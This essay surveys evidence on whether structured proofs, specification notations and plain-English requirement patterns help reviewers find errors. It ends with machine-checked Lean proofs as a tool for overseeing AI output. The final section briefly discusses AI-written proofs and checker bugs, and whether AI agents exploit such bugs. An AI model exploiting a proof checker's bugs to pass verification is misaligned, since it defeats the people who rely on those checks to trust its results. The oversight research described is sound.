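Language models, like people, sometimes make inferences from a formula that is not a premise, a current assumption or an earlier result still in scope. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) includes this as one class in its classification of the errors that models make in structured proofs. The first error in a weaker model's proof is more often one of syntax, while stronger models tend to make their first error in the logic.

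### Lamport's own evidence

Lamport's case for the format rests mostly on his experience. Around 1973 he was expanding a half-page proof of the Schroeder–Bernstein theorem, a basic result about the sizes of sets, from John Kelley's topology textbook. After writing five pages, he realised that Kelley's proof was wrong. Some twenty years later he wanted to use the proof as an example in a lecture, but he reread it several times and could find no fault in it. When he began rewriting it in numbered steps, he found the error again within minutes.

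The format already existed by then. Lamport had first tried it on ordinary theorems in a paper with Martín Abadi, who had already written conventional proofs for it. When they restructured these proofs, they found serious mistakes in almost every one, although the theorems were correct. In their next project, they repeatedly sketched convincing proofs on a blackboard, then found while structuring them that the conjectures were false.

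He had good reason to distrust conventional proofs of algorithms. Aagaard (1994) reports in a mailing-list message, *Errors in published proofs*, that John Rushby and Friedrich von Henke used a verification program to check a proof for one of Lamport's clock-synchronisation algorithms, published in 1986, and found errors in four of its five lemmas and in the main theorem.

These stories make it plausible that restructuring a proof helps its author find errors, but they don't compare restructuring with other methods. An author who spends the same hours expanding a proof in careful prose might find as many errors, and Lamport first found Kelley's error that way. A mathematician who tried to repeat the Kelley exercise missed the error when he wrote a structured proof by hand, and found it only while typing the proof for Lamport to read. Lamport concludes that structure makes it possible to eliminate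 errors but doesn't guarantee it.

Lamport's *How to Write a Proof* contains a proof, several levels deep, that the square root of 2 is irrational. *A Note on "How to Write a Proof"* (1996) describes an attempt to translate that proof into the language of the proof checker Mizar, and cites the result as an example of why formatting cannot guarantee correctness. A careful reader can find one slip without a computer. To prove that two integers m and n have no common factor, Lamport assumes that s divides both and tries to prove that s = 1. But −1 divides every integer, so s could be −1. He needed to add one word, "positive", to the assumption about s. Numbering the steps did not prevent the omission, though it makes it easy to say where the word belongs.

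Lamport also supports his case with an estimate that about a third of published mathematics papers contain serious errors. The evidence, which he called anecdotal in 1993, came from 51 reviews for *Mathematical Reviews* by George Bergman, an algebraist who, unusually for a reviewer, read the papers closely. *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers* (Lamport, 2022) extends the count to all 84 of Bergman's reviews. Lamport judged that 28 of them report a serious error, and that in 11 of those (13% of the 84) a result was wrong as well as its proof. In several talks he had mistakenly said that a third of papers had a wrong result, and he apologises for this in *Errors in Proofs* (Lamport, 2019). By then, SciLogs' *A Computer Scientist Tells Mathematicians How To Write Proofs*, a report on one of his lectures, had repeated the mistake.

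The sample is one reviewer's work in one field, mostly ring theory, and only Lamport classified it. He has some confidence in the count because he got the same total for the first 51 reviews on two occasions about 25 years apart. But one review was borderline the second time, and he classified it to match the earlier total. Even if the 84 papers were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 24% to 44%. The count also doesn't show whether structured proofs contain fewer errors, because nobody has made a similar count for them.

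### Leron's levels

In 1983 the mathematics educator Uri Leron proposed a proof format that he also called structured proofs. He wanted students to see the idea of a proof before its details, whereas Lamport mainly wants to prevent errors. In Leron's format, the top level summarizes the strategy and the lower levels carry it out. Between levels there may be an "elevator", a passage explaining why the author made a particular choice.

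One of his examples is a proof that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. At Level 1 the author supposes that there are only finitely many, p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, with p₁ = 3, and promises a number M with two properties:

- (a) none of the listed primes divides M;
- (b) M has a prime factor that leaves remainder 3.

That factor would be a prime of the form 4k + 3 missing from the list, which is a contradiction. In the elevator, the author looks for M. The first try, 4p₁p₂…pₙ + 1, has property (a) but may lack (b). The second, 4p₁p₂…pₙ + 3, is divisible by 3, so it lacks (a). Leaving 3 out of the product gives M = 4p₂…pₙ + 3, which has both properties. Level 2 contains the checks of (a) and (b). The check of (b) needs a lemma, proved at Level 3, that a product of numbers leaving remainder 1 when divided by 4 also leaves remainder 1.

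The false argument about primes of the form 4k + 1 from the Loughborough experiment closely resembles this proof. In Leron's format, its property (b) would be that M has a prime factor that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. This would need a lemma that a product of numbers leaving remainder 3 never leaves remainder 1, which 3 × 3 = 9 immediately refutes. Leron's format would have given the false claim its own heading, whereas in the original it was one line among ten.

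### Experiments on structure and other reading aids

Leron said that he knew no way to prove or disprove the merits of his method, but others later recommended it as though its merits had been proved. In *Comprehending Structured Proofs* (2014), Fuller, Weber and colleagues tested it on 300 third- and fourth-year mathematics students at leading American universities. Each student read one proof online, either the one about primes or a calculus proof that x³ + 5x = 3x² + sin x has no solution except 0. The researchers randomly assigned each student a linear version, a structured version, or a structured version with an explanation of the format. The students then answered questions without going back to the text. The explanation made no significant difference to scores, so the table combines the two structured groups.

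| Share answering correctly | Calculus, linear (67) | Calculus, structured (135) | Primes, linear (33) | Primes, structured (65) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better summary | 63% | 76% | 67% | 74% |
| Transferring the method | 61% | 53% | 45% | 38% |
| Justification of steps | 85% | 84% | 54% | 40% |
| Applying it to a diagram or example | 69% | 78% | 91% | 63% |

Only two of Fuller and colleagues' nine comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and those two point in opposite directions. The structured version of the calculus proof helped students recognise a summary of it, which is not surprising, since its first level is a summary. The structured version of the prime proof made students worse at following it through with actual numbers. With nine comparisons, there was roughly a one-in-three chance that at least one would look significant by luck. The justification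 questions matter most for finding flaws, and the structured groups did no better on them.

Interviews with 18 other students suggest why. Fourteen complained that the structured proofs jumped around. One kept drawing arrows between a claim at Level 1 and its support at Level 2, because he had forgotten the claim by the time he reached the support. Several liked the summary of the calculus proof, whose method they knew from class, but nobody in the pilot group that read the prime proof praised its summary. An overview seems to help readers who already partly know its content. If so, it would be less helpful to a reviewer facing a new kind of argument. However, these students had never seen the format before, and some colleagues told the researchers that Leron's version of the prime proof was needlessly complicated.

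The results do not carry over directly to Lamport's format, because his proofs put each justification immediately under its claim, while Leron moves it to a later level. Both formats give the reader the goal before the argument for it, and separate evidence supports that order. *Organization and Comprehensibility in Scientific Proofs, or 'Consider a Particle p....'* (Dee-Lucas and Larkin, 1990) reports three experiments with 70 undergraduates in which scientific texts were harder to understand when the proof came before the principle it established.

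Other researchers have kept the linear proof and added help around it. The e-Proofs mentioned earlier do this with recorded commentary. Roy, Inglis and Alcock (2017) reported two studies of them in *Multimedia resources designed to support learning from written proofs*. In the first, 21 students spent 15 minutes with an e-Proof and 28 spent the same time with the printed proof. The groups did about equally well on an immediate test, but two weeks later the e-Proof group had dropped 2.8 points out of 18 and the print group 1.3. In the second study, eye movements indicated that e-Proof readers put in less effort whenever the commentary was off. Students who had used e-Proofs in a course still gave them an average of 25.5 out of 32 in a separate survey, so preferences are a poor guide to how well a format works. The same applies to layouts. Readers in the experiments behind *In the Head of the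 Beholder* generally preferred short proofs drawn as trees, but we can't tell from this whether they would find more errors in them.

*Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the on-screen structured proofs that Lamport hoped for. Readers can click on a claim to see which earlier steps it depends on, and can try the proof on numbers of their choice. One example is the theorem that x² − 1 is not prime if x is a whole number greater than 2. If a reader sets x to 2, the interface flags the steps that fail, because x² − 1 is (x − 1)(x + 1) and the first factor is then 1. In a study with 16 people, those using this interface gave more correct and more detailed answers about a proof than those with the plain proof and a chatbot. The interface runs on a machine-checkable version of the proof, so it is mainly useful for explaining sound proofs. A reviewer who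 suspects a proof is wrong can still use the same technique of trying a value just outside the assumptions.

One experiment did ask readers to find mistakes. Harriman, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Augmented Proof*, redesigned the two-column proofs of school geometry, which list statements on the left and reasons on the right, by grouping the information around standard configurations in the diagram. Secondary school students were significantly better at identifying and correcting mistakes with the new layout than with ordinary two-column proofs. Structure can therefore help readers detect errors, but the ordinary proofs already gave a reason for every statement, so the gain came from the grouping and not from making the author write down reasons.

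### Dividing a specification

Specification writers also have to decide how to divide their work. In the specification language Z, the parts are schemas, named boxes that each declare some variables and state conditions on them. For *The effects of structure on the comprehensibility of formal specifications*, Finney, Fedorec and Fenton (1997) wrote three versions of a Z specification for a company telephone directory. They divided 65 computing students, who were finishing a course of about 40 hours on Z, into three groups balanced by the previous year's marks, and gave each group a different version. The students had an hour to answer 20 questions, which asked them to find things in the specification, explain the notation, say what a line was for and add a feature.

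| Version | Length | Students | Mean score out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large schema | 121 lines | 23 | 20.5 |
| 6 schemas of about 20 lines | 159 lines | 23 | 26.7 |
| 18 small schemas | 165 lines | 19 | 27.5 |

Cutting the block into six raised the mean score by about 6 points, and cutting it further added less than 1. Finney and colleagues conclude that division helps until the parts are about 20 lines long, and that there is no evidence of a benefit beyond that. Both conclusions are less certain than they sound. With three groups to compare, the usual correction (Tukey's) requires a difference of about 6.4 points between the first two. The listed scores differ by 6.1, although Finney and colleagues report that the difference passed this test. For the finer division, the data are compatible with anything from a gain of 6.8 points to a loss of 5.0, so it could have helped as much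 as the first.

Even the best group averaged less than half marks, and no question required a student to find an error. Names and comments, which the researchers kept the same in all three versions, may matter as much as dividing the specification.

### Length, overview and the step that joins the parts

Structured documents are longer. Lamport's first numbered version of the Spivak proof took up about 40% more space than the original, and the divided Z specifications were about a third longer than the single block. Lamport replies that readers can skip the lower levels, but reviewers may not read the proofs at all. When he and a co-author submitted a paper with very long structured proofs, a referee called the style tedious, and none of the first reviewers had read the proofs. The editor found another referee, who read them from the top level down and thought the format might be the only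 way to make such long proofs both detailed and readable. Detail that no reviewer reads may still have helped the authors, but it doesn't improve the review. Lamport suggests writing a full version for the author and the referees, then compressing the lower levels into short paragraphs for print.

The first referee also complained that the proofs did not separate trivial manipulations from surprising steps. Mathematical referees say they look for the hard part of a proof and spend their time there, which is difficult when numbered steps all look alike. Lamport recommends a short proof sketch before the steps, at any level where it helps, to explain the idea and point out the important ones. In 1993 he reported that sceptical readers who check for errors liked his format much more than conventional proofs, while people who wanted to skim were less happy. The first group matters more for a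 safety review, but he was describing readers' reactions, not the errors they found.

Finney and colleagues describe a 1994 study in which Mitchell and others reorganised a published Z specification to separate what the system does from how it presents this to users. Compared with the original, the reorganised version made the system as a whole easier to understand but its parts harder. A reviewer looking for a bad step inside one operation might therefore want a different layout from a reviewer checking whether the operations together make a safe system.

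Local checking also has a more serious weakness, which is that the whole can be wrong even when every part is correct. For example, if two pumps each have a controller that keeps its pressure equal to the other's, both controllers can work correctly without keeping the pressures below 100, as the engineers require.

1. Assume that pump B is below 100. Prove that pump A is below 100.
   *Proof:* A matches B.
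2. Assume that pump A is below 100. Prove that pump B is below 100.
   *Proof:* B matches A.
3. Q.E.D.
   *Proof:* By 1 and 2.

Steps 1 and 2 are both correct. If a different team reviews each pump, both teams will approve. But two pumps at 500 also match each other, so step 3 does not follow. In Lamport's format, if the steps don't combine to prove the theorem, the error is in the Q.E.D. step. If every step including that one is correct, so is the theorem. The European air traffic argument described earlier would fail at the same place, because its last step needs the missing assumption about aircraft passing between regions. These joining steps look like the dullest lines in the document, and the format helps here only if someone is assigned to check them.

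Lamport's levels follow the logic of a proof, whereas engineers tend to divide a safety argument by the parts of the system. Lamport (1997) argues in *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder* that writing a specification as a set of components and reasoning about each one separately is "of little use". With the pumps, a proof about the pair would have to start from the initial pressure, which neither team had any reason to ask about, and show that no later change takes it past 100.

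## Symbols, names and plain-English versions of specifications

Reviewers have to read each line of a specification correctly, however the author divides it. Even people trained in a notation misread it, sometimes just because of the spacing. In 2+3 × 4+1, the spacing suggests adding first, which gives 5 × 5 = 25, but multiplication comes first, so the answer is 15.

In some specification languages, spaces also carry meaning. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, describe a case from Electrum, a language for specifying how a system changes over time, in which "after" means "in the next step". They asked students to formalise the requirement that whenever a red light is on, it turns off in the next step and on again in the step after that. One answer was:

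> always (Red after (not Red) and (not Red) after Red)

This looks natural because in English "after" connects two things. In Electrum it applies only to what follows it, and Electrum treated the space in front of it as a hidden "and". Electrum accepted the formula because it was grammatical, even though it requires the light to be both on and off at every step, which is impossible. The maintainers of Alloy, the language that Electrum extends, agreed to allow the hidden "and" only at line breaks. Greenman and colleagues replaced "after" with "next_state" in their last survey.

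### Matching words and meaningful names

A reader can know every symbol and still reason badly with them. Suppose that an aircraft specification contains the rule mode = landing ⇒ gear = down, and that a reviewer has four log entries, each with one reading missing:

- mode = landing, gear unknown;
- mode = cruise, gear unknown;
- mode unknown, gear = down;
- mode unknown, gear = up.

Only the entry with mode = landing and the entry with gear = up could break the rule. A reader with *matching bias* checks the entry with gear = down instead of the one with gear = up, because "gear = down" appears in the rule.

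Psychologists have long known that people make reasoning errors in everyday language. Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot (1996), in *Reasoning about formal software specifications*, found that people make many of the same errors with formal specifications, where the logic is explicit. According to Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Vinter's experiments showed matching bias in computer scientists trained in Z. When a specification referred to real things, participants also tended to reason informally about those things instead of from the formulas. Years of experience with formal methods predicted accuracy best. Short courses helped people to read specifications but not to interpret them correctly.

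Siu and colleagues also describe a 2014 study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, who present it as a more hopeful counterpoint. Students in a specification course recognised the symbols of Z correctly 89% of the time, but were right only 79% of the time about logical implications and 63% about incomplete operations.

If references to real things encourage informal reasoning, meaningful names have a drawback, but they can also improve comprehension. *Measuring the comprehensibility of Z specifications* (Finney, Rennolls and Fedorec, 1998) reports an experiment in which undergraduates and postgraduates answered three questions about Z specifications that differed in their names, comments and structure. Across the whole group, only meaningful names significantly improved comprehension, although structure did help in the telephone-directory experiment described earlier. Names, comments and structure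 all affected how comprehensible the group rated the specifications. Among the students who answered all three questions correctly, only comments made a significant difference, presumably to how long they took, since their scores were equal.

For most readers, then, the name on_grnd is better than x₇. But the name can also lead a reviewer to assume that the variable is true exactly when the aircraft is on the ground, and whether that holds depends on the sensors and the software. A reviewer could guard against this by rereading the formula with letters in place of the names, though none of these experiments tested that.

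### Always, eventually and until

Many safety requirements concern the order in which things happen. Engineers often write them in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds a few operators to "and", "or", "not" and "if". Suppose that a machine has a guard and a motor, and behaves like this:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 and every later step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard closed | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
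| Motor stopped | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

A sequence of this kind is a *trace*. Here is how some formulas apply to it:

- *always(closed)* is false, because the guard opens at step 4.
- *eventually(stopped)* is true, because the motor has stopped at step 3.
- *next_state(closed)* is true, because the guard is closed at step 2.
- *closed until stopped* is true, because the motor does stop and the guard is closed at every step before that.
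- *closed*, with no operator, is true, because it concerns step 1 only.

Greenman and colleagues found that people often misread "until". Some think the guard has to open as soon as the motor stops, and would wrongly reject this trace, where the guard is still closed at step 3. A more common mistake is to think that "closed until stopped" is true if the guard stays closed for ever and the motor never stops, even though the formula requires it to stop.

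After a first round that collected candidate misconceptions, the researchers tested 57 students on an applied logic course, 29 researchers who had met LTL before, and 11 students from a later year of the course, who explained their reasoning aloud. Half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 forgot, when translating a formula into English, that the second part of an "until" has to happen. Overall, the shares of wrong translations were:

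| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English into formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always". Readers also assumed an "always" that wasn't there, so they read "if Red, then Red three steps later" as a rule about every step, when it applied only to the first.

Another error is harder to see. The researchers asked for a formula meaning that the red light is on in exactly one step, and some people wrote:

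> eventually (Red and next_state (always (not Red)))

This formula allows the light to flash any number of times before it goes off for good, because "eventually" can refer to the last time the light is on. It seems right because it does require the light to be on at some point and off for ever afterwards. Fifteen students and two formal methods researchers made this error, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper. A reviewer who shares the author's misconception will approve such a formula, however carefully they read it. Greenman and colleagues began the project after two of them attended a talk in which the speaker made a mistake in a short introduction to LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience, some of whom knew LTL, spotted it.

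The students all came from one course at one university, and everyone worked on abstract formulas without the software normally used with them. That software would catch some of these errors, but not when the system and the formula are wrong in the same way. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated tutor built around the catalogue of misconceptions.

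### Requirements in restricted English

One way to avoid symbols is a pattern language, a fixed set of English sentences that each stand for a formula. An engineer chooses a sentence such as "if R holds, then S holds after at most 1 second" and fills in R and S. In *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, Henkel, Hauff and colleagues tested whether people understand these sentences as the formulas define them. Most of the 36 people whose answers they analysed were computer scientists or requirements engineers. Each person compared 17 sentence patterns with four timing diagrams per pattern and judged whether the behaviour in each diagram met the requirement. A program determined the correct answers.

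The 26 participants who were new to the language got 75% of the answers right, and the 10 with some training got 79%, not a significant difference. Guessing would give 50%. Experience in formal logic was strongly correlated with the number of correct answers (0.65), whereas experience in requirements engineering was not significantly correlated with it (0.23). The researchers had deliberately included many awkward cases, so accuracy on ordinary requirements should be higher. For "it is always the case that R holds", it was 99%. Some other phrases did much worse:

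| Phrase | What many readers missed | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| "once R becomes satisfied" | R has to change from false to true; being true from the start doesn't count | 11–17% |
| "then T holds afterwards" | T has to hold immediately | 42–53% |
| "then S holds after at most 1 second" | S may begin at the same moment as R | 47–58% |
| "if R holds, then S holds as well" | S may also hold without R | 64% |

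Reviewers are probably less likely to catch a misreading when scores are far below 50% than when they are near it. If about half of the readers are wrong, two reviewers who compare notes have a good chance of discovering that they disagree. But nearly everyone misread "once R becomes satisfied" in the same way, by assuming that R had been false just before the diagram began, so a review meeting would probably not expose the error. For example, most reviewers would expect the requirement "once the temperature exceeds the limit, the alarm sounds for at least 10 seconds" to cover a machine that is already too hot when someone switches it on, but formally it doesn't.

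The designers had also introduced an ambiguity of their own by giving one phrase two meanings. In "R holds after at most 5 seconds", R has to stay true from then on, but in "if Q holds, then R holds after at most 5 seconds", R only has to be true for some stretch of time. Henkel and colleagues attribute this to an oversight made while extending the language. Participants got 53% of the relevant questions right for the unconditional sentence and about 90% for the conditional one, so most of them gave the conditional sentence its weaker meaning, but they were divided on the unconditional one. The researchers propose adding "persistently" and "immediately" where the formulas require them, but they worry that too many such adverbs would make the sentences hard to read.

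### Judging everything that a specification allows

Reviewing a specification is harder than deciding whether one trace satisfies a formula, because the reviewer has to judge whether every behaviour the specification allows is acceptable. Siu and colleagues tested this kind of review with a game of capture the flag on a grid. The robot's specification was in signal temporal logic (STL), which adds time limits to the operators of LTL. G[0,10] means "at every step from 0 to 10" and F[0,10] means "at some step from 0 to 10".

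For example, suppose that the robot starts at home and has to fetch a flag and bring it back without touching an opponent. Someone proposes this specification:

> F[0,10] at_flag ∧ F[0,20] at_home ∧ G[0,10] ¬near_opponent

The specification allows losing plans as well as winning ones. A reader can easily imagine a winning plan, in which the robot reaches the flag at step 8, returns home by step 16 and keeps clear of opponents. But the robot is at home at step 0, which already satisfies the condition for returning, so it never has to go back. It may also run into an opponent after step 10.

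The experiment had 62 participants, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. After an introduction and some practice questions with feedback, each judged 30 specifications drawn at random from a set of 60, and received more money for more correct answers. There were three possible answers:

- valid, meaning that every plan that satisfies the specification wins;
- invalid, because no plan can satisfy it;
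- invalid, because some plan satisfies it and loses.

Participants saw some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English text with one condition on each line, and some as decision trees.

Participants averaged 45% correct, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the 60 specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have averaged 50%. The format made no significant difference. Length and depth of nesting didn't either, although all the specifications were short, with 17 to 49 symbols. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but their scores varied widely.

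Participants were right more often than wrong about valid specifications, but the reverse was true for specifications that allowed a loss. Both differences were large, at 0.82 and 1.12 standard deviations. Siu and colleagues call this pattern *affirmation bias*. They suggest that people looked for a winning plan and stopped when they found one, which shows that a specification *can* lead to a win, but not that it always does.

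In signal detection terms, this pattern fits a reluctance to flag (a positive c). It doesn't show whether participants could also tell good specifications from bad ones, and Siu and colleagues did not calculate d′. Warning participants that half of the specifications were invalid might have improved their scores if the problem was mostly bias, but it would only have made them reject more of everything if they couldn't work out what the specifications allowed. The scoring may also understate how many flaws participants noticed, because those who flagged a losing specification as impossible to satisfy got no credit.

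Participants were only 0.09 standard deviations more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Those who knew formal methods were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. After the experiment, participants tended to say they preferred the English text, although it had not made them measurably more accurate.

This last result suggests that the symbols were not the main obstacle. The English version removed them, but readers still had to work out what the combined conditions allowed. The evidence isn't conclusive, because failing to find a significant difference between formats doesn't prove that there is none.

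Researchers often say that temporal logic makes a robot's behaviour easy for people to interpret. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made claims of this kind. None had tested the claim on anyone but its authors.

### Asking reviewers for examples

If people stop at the first winning plan, having to construct several might help them. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 55 people and a simpler game, in which a robot had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming next to an opponent. Each participant judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. One group only gave judgements. The other two groups also had to draw paths on the grid. They had to draw three paths that satisfied the specification and won before they could answer "valid", or one that satisfied it and lost before they could answer "invalid". In one of these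 two groups, the software checked each path against the specification and rejected those that broke it.

| Group | Accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement only | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Paths without feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Paths with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than guessing, but the differences in accuracy between them were not significant. The overall accuracy of 65% ± 15% is not directly comparable with the 45% in the earlier study, because there were two possible answers instead of three. The researchers left out eight people who had given up, which left only about 15 in each group. With groups this small, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 6 percentage points from drawing paths with feedback to a gain of about 16, which would matter a great deal in practice.

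The paths people drew suggest why the exercise helped so little. Without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the specification they were supposed to satisfy. When a specification was invalid, the people who wrongly accepted it were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it. They had found real winning plans and treated them as evidence that every plan wins. Three winning paths prove little, because a single losing path that obeys the specification is enough to show that it is invalid. The people who correctly rejected an invalid specification more often relied on a path that it ruled out, so some of them reached the right answer for the wrong reason.

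A few participants found a better approach. One wrote, "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged". Such a robot would follow any losing plan the specification allows, so imagining one directs attention to those plans.

Hurley and colleagues did not find affirmation bias in their 2024 experiment, where whether a specification was valid had no significant effect on accuracy. The evidence for the bias therefore comes mainly from the 2023 experiment, with some support from other work. Siu and colleagues report that Vinter had seen it in people reading Z. They also reanalysed the trace questions from Greenman and colleagues. In one of the three rounds, people were right significantly more often than wrong about traces that satisfied the formula, but not about traces that didn't. The 2024 experiment had only ten questions per person and may have been too small to detect the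 bias. It also offered two answers instead of three, which made rejecting a specification simpler because participants didn't have to decide how it failed.

### A diagram that helped

In *Experimental Comparison of the Comprehensibility of a UML-based Formal Specification*, Razali, Snook and colleagues report a more encouraging result. They compared specifications in B, a formal notation similar in purpose to Z, with specifications that combined B with diagrams from the Unified Modelling Language (UML), which software designers use widely. One kind of diagram showed the types of object in the system, and the other showed how an object changes state. Each of 41 students answered five questions about a system specified in B alone and five about a different system in the combined notation. Half of the students started with B alone and half with the combined notation.

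The researchers divided each student's marks by the minutes spent answering. The average was 0.75 marks per minute with the diagrams and 0.66 without. After allowing for the order of the sessions, the gain was about 0.09, or 13%. On the question that asked students to change the specification, the gain was about 0.27, or nearly 40%. Both gains were statistically significant, but their confidence intervals are wide. The interval for the overall gain runs from 0.01 to 0.16 marks per minute.

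As in the other experiments, preferences did not match performance. Of the 34 students who gave an opinion, 15 preferred B alone and 10 preferred the combined notation. They had been taught B for about nine hours and the combination for only one, so familiarity may explain the preference for B. Eight students had missed the hour on the combination, and seven of them still scored faster with the diagrams.

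This result doesn't contradict the failures on the grid, because the students had different tasks. They interpreted symbols, traced inputs to outputs, related the model to the real system and made changes. For such tasks, a diagram of the transitions between states saves readers from searching through five pages of text. The students didn't have to judge whether the specification allowed something harmful, and the measure of understanding included speed, so a student who answered equally well in less time counted as understanding better. The students had also taken courses in formal methods, whereas most participants in the game experiments had only a short introduction. The diagrams also added a view of the whole system, while the indented text and decision trees only rearranged the conditions in the formula.

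People with no training in logic can also do well when the task is small enough. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a user study of an interface for asking a simulated driver to show particular kinds of behaviour. Participants were good at writing and reading queries that the software expressed in temporal logic. Some did not understand the constraints on what could happen during the behaviour and mostly ignored them, but in a safety specification such constraints can be what prevents an accident.

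### Reading a formula back to its author

No one seems to have repeated the grid experiments since 2024. Recent research has turned to language models that write the formulas, which leaves people to check that a formula means what they intended. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes giving these people a short explanation of each part of the formula and a timeline drawing of it.

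In *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026), the software translates the formula back into English. In one example, a user asks for a blind to "remain closed for the next 5 minutes". The model writes F[0,300] closed, and a separate step, given only the formula, translates it as "the blind is closed at some point within the next 300 seconds". The user objects, and the model replaces F with G. This task is easier than the one Siu and colleagues set, because the user compares one sentence with an intention and doesn't have to consider every possible plan.

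The best models correctly translated about 89% of 500 expert-written requirements into formulas at the first attempt. With corrections, the figure rose to 99.2%, counting as correct every formula that an automatic judge accepted. Experts who checked 634 accepted formulas found only five wrong. In a test of the judge on 400 cases, its one false acceptance involved a mixture of "and" and "or" whose grouping remained unclear. English often leaves such grouping ambiguous, while brackets in a formula would make it clear.

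Ye and Yin also replaced the judge with people, who accepted a formula in 202 of 280 sessions. The experts audited only the automatic judge's acceptances, so nobody knows how many of the 202 were right. That matters if people tend to approve what they are shown. When the researchers made the automatic judge wrongly accept formulas at a rate of 10%, one weaker model's acceptance rate rose to 92%, while the share that was correct fell from 76% to 62.5%. The strongest model lost only about two points, because it offered the judge fewer wrong formulas.

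Users can also judge examples instead of sentences. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the software looks for a trace that satisfies one candidate formula but not another, and asks the user whether that behaviour is acceptable. Suppose a robot has to deliver what it picks up. One candidate requires a delivery at some point after every pickup, which allows the robot to pick up twice and then deliver once. The software shows the user this sequence and discards the candidate if the user rejects the behaviour. Users therefore don't have to find the revealing case themselves, as participants in the grid experiments did. But the software can only choose between the formulas it is considering, and the method assumes that the user knows which behaviour is right.

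## Machine-checked proofs and what is left for people to read

While the tools just described help people judge whether a formula means what its author intended, a proof checker tests whether a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions, whatever those mean. The author gives it a file containing definitions, the statement of a theorem and a proof, all in a formal language. In Lean, as *AIProver* (2026) explains, a theorem is a type and a proof is a term of that type. A type is a category of object, such as "whole number", and programming languages routinely check that a program declared to return a whole number doesn't return a word. Similarly, a theorem's type is the category of its proofs, and a small program in Lean called the kernel checks that the submitted proof belongs to that category.

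If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems in the file and its libraries. The kernel doesn't check whether the statement is the one the author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but its natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and nobody can prove it.

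If a mistake made a statement impossible to prove, the author would discover it when every attempt at a proof failed. A mistake that makes a statement weaker than intended causes no such failures, because the weaker statement is easier to prove.

### How far to trust the checker

Authors can leave gaps in Lean too, by writing "sorry" where a proof should be. Lean's editor puts a double tick beside a finished theorem, but the tick also appears if the theorem relies on an unfinished lemma. The Lean reference manual therefore recommends the command #print axioms, which lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other results. The list normally contains at most Lean's three standard axioms, plus an entry called sorryAx if the proof is unfinished.

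The manual classes unreviewed AI-written proofs with malicious ones. For high-risk cases, it describes a tool called comparator. The reviewer writes the theorem statement in a separate, trusted file, and comparator builds the submitted proof in isolation and checks that it proves exactly that statement, though the reviewer can still write the wrong statement.

The kernel can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, and the kernel accepted it. Lean's creator, de Moura, traces this to a missing check (*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, 2026). The independent checker nanoda, in a version a week out of date, also accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug. The developers had a fix an hour after the report. By October, Lean came with four extra checkers (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with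 Verified Kernels*, 2026). One of them, con-leche, has its own machine-checked proof that it can't accept a contradiction, assuming that set theory is consistent and that the compiler has no bugs. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), its developer, Breitner, recalls that people used it in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a checker bug without being told to.

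Running the check can also be difficult. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's writer to look at the company's 13 million lines of Lean on Fermat's Last Theorem, the writer's computer ran out of memory. The code compiled only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### What people still have to read

*Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on using formal methods to oversee AI, argues that formalization reduces the human job to checking that the formal statement is the intended theorem. For a safety theorem, the job includes reading:

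- the theorem statement, with all its hypotheses, meaning the conditions under which the conclusion holds;
- every definition that the statement uses, and every definition that those definitions use;
- the list of axioms, which does not include the hypotheses;
- the argument that the real system resembles the mathematical model.

A reader who trusts the checker can skip the proofs, which usually make up most of the text. *Lean Atlas* (2026) describes a tool that starts from a chosen theorem and picks out only the declarations that can change its meaning.

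The part left for people to read can still be long. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Of its 43.1 million lines of Lean code, about 5,600 contain the definitions a reader would need to check. These include the definitions of most of the 26 exceptional groups on the list, and the Xena post's writer had met nobody who claimed to have checked those. The post calls the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the formal list left out a group, the theorem would be false and Axiom could not have proved it. But a definition loose enough to admit extra groups would only have made the proof easier, so the proof's existence is not evidence against that kind of error.

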